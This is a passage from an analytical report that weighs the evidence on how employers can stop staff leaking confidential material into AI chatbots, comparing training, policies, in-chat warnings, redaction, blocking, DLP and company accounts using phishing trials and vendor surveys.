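Experts leak sensitive material too. Almost half of the privacy and security professionals in Cisco's study had put employee data into AI tools, and some machine learning researchers broke an explicit promise not to use AI in their reviews. But the evidence does not show that security experts leak more than other workers. The surveys that found higher rates of unapproved use among them compared poorly matched groups, and nobody has compared how often experts and other workers put restricted material in the wrong place.

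Knowledge can still help. Most of the surveyed reviewers said they had kept their promise. Legal staff, who presumably know the most about confidentiality, do more of their AI work on company accounts than the other departments with published figures, though this may be because they have better tools. Knowing that a contract is confidential helps only if the employee also knows how their AI account handles the text and has another way to finish on time.

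The evidence on rank shows only that executives admit to more unapproved use than their staff. Executives may also get exceptions more easily and face weaker enforcement, but the support for this comes from individual cases. Their leaks could matter more even if they are no more frequent, because executives are more likely to have sensitive material such as merger plans.

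## Training and policy compared with technical controls

Employers use training and written policies to try to change what staff know and intend, and technical controls such as blocks, data-loss prevention (DLP) and company accounts to change what staff can do on a work computer. A warning that appears while an employee is using an AI tool falls in between, because software displays it but the employee decides whether to continue.

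A trial would be the most convincing way to compare these measures, but nobody appears to have published one. An employer would randomly assign staff to training, a technical control or neither, then count how often each group leaked sensitive material to AI tools. Each group would have a similar number of heavy AI users, so their habits would not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

Large employers could run a trial comparing training with technical controls. Netskope reported that 3% of AI users at a typical organisation broke a data policy each month. An employer would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2% in a single month. The employer would find it harder to learn what staff did on devices it does not monitor, so a control that merely moved leaks to those devices would look like a success.

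The best experiments on security training are about phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or file or giving away a password.

### Two large phishing experiments

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation in California. The trial randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months of 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email that had fooled them.

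Training reduced the failure rate only slightly, to 1.7 percentage points below the control group's. On a simple average across the ten emails used, about 138 of every 1,000 untrained recipients clicked, compared with 120 of every 1,000 trained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, but almost 31% fell for one about holiday policy.

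More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had not. Finishing a static page was not linked to lower odds. The interactive exercises may work better, but they also take more effort, so the people who finished them may have been more careful to begin with.

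Staff also had to take an annual general security course. Ho and colleagues found that people who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. They took this as a sign that the course did little, which is plausible because earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months. But the study had no group exempt from the course, and a course with a permanent benefit would have produced the same result.

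Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money would probably get more from technical measures than from training. One example is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website. Their trial did not test any such measure, so this is their judgement.

An earlier experiment did test training and a software measure on the same workforce. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. A third of them saw a short warning above each email that it looked suspicious, another third saw a longer warning that listed the reasons, and the rest saw no warning. Separately, half of the employees received a training page if they fell for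 an email, but reading it was optional.

| Setting | Clicks | Share of emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 3.3% |
| No training page | 3,087 | 5.2% |
| Training page | 3,593 | 6.1% |

Warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the detailed version was not significantly better than the short one. The group with training clicked 16% more than the group without it. These click comparisons assume groups of equal size, which is very nearly true. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the training page said seeing it made them feel safe, so it may have given some people false confidence. However, only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire.

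The result for warnings is a best case because the company put warnings on every fake email the warned groups received but not on genuine emails that looked suspicious. Ordinary software would miss some attacks and flag some harmless messages, and staff who had seen many false alarms would probably heed the warnings less.

A later, smaller study by Lain and other researchers, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), was slightly more favourable to training. According to Ho and colleagues, it found that training led to small improvements, but trained staff did no better than staff who had only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the reminder rather than from what the training taught.

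Some evidence does favour training. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. They also cite many laboratory experiments in which training made people better at spotting phishing. But the Korean finding is a correlation, and the laboratory results may not hold at work, because volunteers tend to read material that busy employees close.

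### How pasting differs from phishing

Training employees to recognise danger can do little to stop those who already see the risk and decide to take it. Phishing works by deceiving people who are usually trying to follow the rules. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a personal AI account has not been deceived, and may well know the rule but break it to get a summary.

This suggests that training would work even less well against leaks to AI tools, at least when people leak knowingly. It could work better against leaks caused by ignorance. Most of the ChatGPT users whom Nirschl and colleagues surveyed wrongly expected OpenAI to anonymise their personal information. An employer could correct that belief quickly, whereas attackers keep changing their emails. Nobody has measured what share of leaks comes from ignorance, so it is unclear how many leaks such a lesson could prevent.

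Warnings may also be less effective here, because employees often already know that a contract is confidential, whereas a warning on a phishing email gives the recipient new information. The emails about consequences may be more relevant because they raise the employee's estimate of the chance of trouble, which matters whether someone pastes carelessly or on purpose.

### What written policies achieve

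Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, reported that 98% of the security leaders in BlackFog's November survey said their organisation had an AI policy, and 47% knew of sensitive data exposed through an AI tool at their organisation. Well over nine in ten of the organisations with a known exposure must therefore have had a policy. Too few organisations lacked a policy for the survey to show whether policies reduce exposure.

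Employees can't follow a policy they don't know, and according to UpGuard's *68% of Security Leaders Admit to Unauthorized AI Usage* (2025), only 52% of employees were familiar with their company's AI policy. Others know the policy and break it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that violated their employer's policies. That figure would include harmless violations, such as checking grammar with an unapproved chatbot, so it doesn't measure leaks.

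Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which banning employees' own AI tools leaves about as much risk as a basic approach. The result of such a model depends on its assumptions about how many people ignore the ban, which is what an employer would want to measure.

The best evidence that a written rule can change behaviour is ICML's randomised comparison of its two AI policies for reviewers. The stricter policy raised the share of apparently human-written reviews by about 13 percentage points. But ICML reminded reviewers of the rule on every paper and could reject their own submissions if they broke it. An employee who clicked "I agree" on a 20-page policy two years ago has had no such reminders and has little reason to fear a penalty.

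In BlackFog's survey, 35% of leaders said their organisation had a written list of what staff must not enter into AI tools but no technical means of enforcing it. The Victorian privacy regulator had rejected that approach as too weak for child protection staff when it ordered their department to block AI tools.

### Warnings and redaction in the chat window

Software can also offer to redact the sensitive parts of a text, leaving the employee with a version they can still use. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested this on 188 people in the United States, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. A chatbot interviewed the participants about using AI in job interviews, a subject people may be reluctant to discuss openly. Afterwards, 60 received suggested edits, such as replacing the name of a school district with "school district", 62 could edit the transcript without help,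 and 66 could not edit it.

The suggestions cut the number of personal details by 41.2%. Unaided editing increased it by 2.6%, partly because some people added to their answers. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Both editing groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, so asking staff how safe they feel would be a poor way to judge such a tool. With the suggestions, the quarter who had revealed the most, and so most needed help, removed 36% of their personal details on average, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the least.

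These people were editing information about themselves after the conversation had ended. An employee working on a client's file under a deadline has less to lose personally and less time to edit.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) examined tasks closer to ordinary office work. Ten computer science students drafted emails, sorted customer complaints and searched contracts in an imitation of ChatGPT. In their first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send details such as names, addresses or social security numbers. The students could use it to remove or disguise the details, or they could send them unchanged.

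Nine students tried to send sensitive details in the main tasks. Three disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. One student who accepted the help said, "Normally, I wouldn't". Convenience seems to have mattered at least as much as new knowledge, which fits the idea that people protect information when it takes little effort.

By design, the panel ignored some sensitive material, including bank account numbers and insurance details. Only one student looked for it. Four others noticed some or suspected it was there, but did nothing. A tool that catches most secrets could therefore make people less careful with the rest, although these students had not been careful without it either. Another protection had a similar effect on one student, who stopped disguising details after opting out of model training, even though the text still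 went to the provider.

Another student admitted being more careful with their own contact details than with someone else's. If many employees do the same, studies in which people share their own information will overstate how well warnings protect clients' information.

The study had no separate control group, and every student saw the panel in the second session, so practice could account for some of the change. It had only ten participants, and they used invented data, so it shows how people respond to a warning but not how often they respond that way.

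### Stopping once and changing a habit

A warning that stops one paste is useful even if the employee learns nothing, as long as it appears again next time. Lasting change in behavior matters when the employee moves to a device or tool without warnings. In Nezhad and colleagues' study, four students began leaving out some sensitive details by hand after seeing the panel, which suggests that a lesson can carry over within a session. The researchers did not test whether the lesson lasted a week.

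In a longer study, *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser extension that flagged problems in their conversations, such as flattery, false confidence and exposed private information. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks of AI, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Privacy was only one of the extension's 14 categories, so the study is weak evidence about leaks.

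The design would also be poor at preventing leaks. The flags appeared after the chatbot had replied, when the text had already been sent. The extension checked each exchange by sending it to a second language model, by default one from a different provider. An employer that copied this design would send each confidential document to two companies instead of one. By contrast, the panel that Nezhad and colleagues built checked text inside the browser.

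People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect researchers call habituation. Employees in the phishing experiment saw at most eight warnings in 15 months, whereas LayerX recorded an average of at least three pastes of sensitive data a day per employee through non-corporate accounts. If each paste triggered a ten-second warning, an employee would spend almost two hours a year reading warnings, and would probably soon stop reading them. An employer could reduce the problem by warning only about the most dangerous material, such as passwords.

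Companies that sell DLP software could provide much better evidence, because it can record what users do after each warning. Netskope recommends coaching users but does not report how many of them stop. That number alone would not show whether warnings work, since some people would have changed their minds anyway and others send the same text an hour later. A company could measure the effect by randomly switching off the warning for a small share of the pastes that its rules warn about but don't block, then comparing the results.

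### What redaction misses

A document can still reveal sensitive information after names are removed. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that redaction tools offer only surface protection. Tools that look for listed words or categories miss information that is sensitive because of its context, and attackers can often use the remaining text to work out what the tool removed. For example, someone who knew the industry would soon identify the company in a memo about closing "[COMPANY]'s only factory in [TOWN]".

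These attacks require someone to obtain the redacted text and study it. Redaction may still help against a less determined reader, such as a contractor checking chats for abuse.

Employees may also worry that redaction will spoil the answer. In *SPILLage* (2026), which tested AI agents that shop on Amazon and eBay, removing irrelevant details mostly helped. One agent did better without them in five of six tests, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and slightly worse in the sixth. The paper also reports an overall rise for this agent from 73.4% to 99.4%, but a gain that large is inconsistent with the six results. Shopping is an easy case because a shoe search does not need the buyer's medical history. A lawyer who wants a contract checked may need to keep most of its details.

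### Blocking and what moves out of sight

Netskope concludes that blocks have "generally been very effective", mainly because the average organisation went from using six AI apps to only eight in a year, while the number Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600. About 90% of organisations block at least one AI app that someone is trying to use, and the average organisation blocks ten.

The number of blocked apps, ten, is a better guide to the effect of blocking than the comparison with 1,600 apps, which overstates it because a typical office would never have used most of them. If staff would otherwise have kept using all ten, the average organisation would have had 18 apps instead of eight. The real effect on regular use is likely to be smaller, because staff would probably have visited some of the ten only once, out of curiosity.

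Among the 1% of organisations with the most apps, the number rose from 47 to 89. Netskope attributes this to laxer controls. These organisations may also be larger or keener on AI than others, and Netskope has not published a comparison of similar organisations with and without blocks.

An employer that blocks ten obscure AI tools but leaves ChatGPT open has dealt with only a small part of the problem, because ChatGPT alone accounts for about 70% of sensitive submissions in the data from Harmonic Security and LayerX. The employer may still have blocked the tools with the worst terms. Organisations most often block ZeroGPT, which needs the whole text to check whether it is AI-generated. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, is a close second.

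Blocks also depend partly on people obeying them. UpGuard's press release does not specify whether the 41% who find a way around blocks are a share of all employees or only of those who had met a block. It also does not specify how often they did it, so someone who got around a block once for a harmless task would count the same as someone who does it every day. The figure is also self-reported.

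The 41% who get around a block may include the heaviest users, who have the most to lose from it. Suppose 100 employees leak material through a chatbot, and the 41 who get around the block were responsible for 70% of the leaks. The block would then stop 59% of the people but only 30% of the leaks.

The published cases do not show how much AI use moves to personal devices, rather than stopping, when an employer blocks the tools. The Australian infrastructure operator that blocked AI tools early could not see use on those devices, and Samsung has not published figures on whether its ban reduced leaks.

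DLP that blocks by content is more selective, letting staff use a tool but stopping certain material from going into it. Netskope reports that half of organisations use DLP for AI apps, compared with 63% for personal cloud apps such as private file storage. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many leaks it prevents. Vendors count the attempts their rules stopped, but not the secrets those rules failed to recognise. DLP that only raises alerts, as CISA's monitoring apparently did, doesn't prevent leaks.

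Controls designed around employees typing into websites may also miss AI agents. In BlackFog's survey, 56% of security leaders said that agents acting for employees fell outside their organisation's existing controls.

### Company accounts

Giving people a good approved tool removes much of the reason to break the rules. One participant in the interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues said that staff who don't get tools from their employer will "find a way to get the tools".

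Netskope's figures seem to support this. The share of AI users with a personal account fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with a company account rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%, which suggests that a company account does not always replace a personal one.

However, the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. Applying Netskope's percentages to an organisation that started with 100 AI users gives roughly these numbers:

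| Accounts used | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
| Company only | 21 | 159 |
| All AI users | about 100 | 300 |

The number of people using a personal account rose from about 78 to 141, even though their share fell. These figures are approximate because they combine averages that may come from different organisations. Even so, the share could have fallen without anyone giving up a personal account, if most new users started on a company one.

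The company accounts could still have helped, since some of those newcomers might otherwise have opened personal accounts. Netskope's data can't show whether they did, because employers that bought company accounts may have begun blocking personal ones at the same time, and some personal use may have moved to devices Netskope does not monitor. A large employer could test the effect by giving company accounts to its departments in random order over several months. If personal use fell in each department soon after it received its accounts, and not before, the accounts would be the likely cause.

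A company account does not prevent every leak. Coker reports that 77% of the incidents in BlackFog's survey involved a company-approved AI tool. BlackFog's chief executive, Darren Williams, used the results to argue that deciding which tools to allow is not enough.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the 77% does not show that approved tools are riskier than unapproved ones. If about 77% of a company's AI use went through approved tools, approved and unapproved use would be equally likely to involve an incident. Employers also watch approved tools more closely, so they are more likely to notice incidents there. Only 62% of the leaders could identify which users or departments were sending data to AI tools, and 48% could produce a record of what kinds of data had left the company.

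If a firm has approved ChatGPT and an employee pastes a contract into a personal account, a security leader could truthfully answer that the incident involved an approved tool. BlackFog's figure probably mixes such cases with leaks through properly managed company accounts, and an employer would need different remedies for the two.

Coker's article does not compare how often organisations with and without technical controls had an incident. Even that comparison could mislead, because organisations with better monitoring find more of their own leaks.

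### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Most relevant result | Evidence on AI leaks | Cost to users | Does it bind senior staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Phishing failures fell 1.7 points in one trial; clicks rose 16% in another | None from trials | Time on courses | No |
| Written policy | 13 points more human-written reviews at ICML | One randomised test, of AI use rather than leaks | Depends on the permitted alternative | On paper |
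| Warnings | Two-thirds fewer phishing clicks | Ten students, no control group | Repeated interruptions | No, they can continue |
| Suggested redaction | 41% fewer personal details | One randomised study, outside work | A few clicks and some lost context | No, they can decline |
| Blocking tools | Apps in use rose only from six to eight | No comparison group | High without a good alternative | Yes, unless exempt |
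| DLP that blocks by content | No reliable estimate | Counts of blocked attempts | False alarms | Yes, unless exempt |
| Company accounts | Personal use fell from 78% to 47% of AI users | No comparison group | Low if the tool is good | Only if they use them |

Training and warnings have the best experimental evidence, but most of it comes from tests on phishing. The measures that act most directly on leaks to AI tools, such as blocking software, have the weakest evidence. This is partly because of who collects the data. A hospital can publish a disappointing result about its training, but a company that sells blocking software has little reason to look for evidence that blocking works poorly.

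The case for technical controls therefore rests partly on how they work. If a rule recognises a password and blocks it, the password does not reach the provider, whatever the employee knows or intends. That much is clear without a trial, but a trial is needed to find out how many secrets the rule misses and how many employees take their work elsewhere because of it.

Measures that rely on cooperation may fail with senior staff in particular. More than a third of the decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey said they would defy a ban on AI. It is unclear whether training works better or worse on senior staff than on others, because neither phishing experiment reported results by rank, although Lain and colleagues' participants included managers.

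Technical blocks apply whether or not executives agree with them, but executives can get exceptions, as CISA's acting head did. Some of the Australian operators had a formal process for granting exceptions, in which someone accepted the risk and the organisation trusted the person who asked. An employer can limit the damage by letting an executive use ChatGPT but blocking uploads of restricted files.

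Company accounts avoid that contest because executives may want to use them anyway. But some executives avoid approved tools because their employer can see how often they use AI. The employer could partly address this by limiting who can read usage records and telling staff what the records contain, though nobody appears to have tested whether that would bring executives back to the approved tools.
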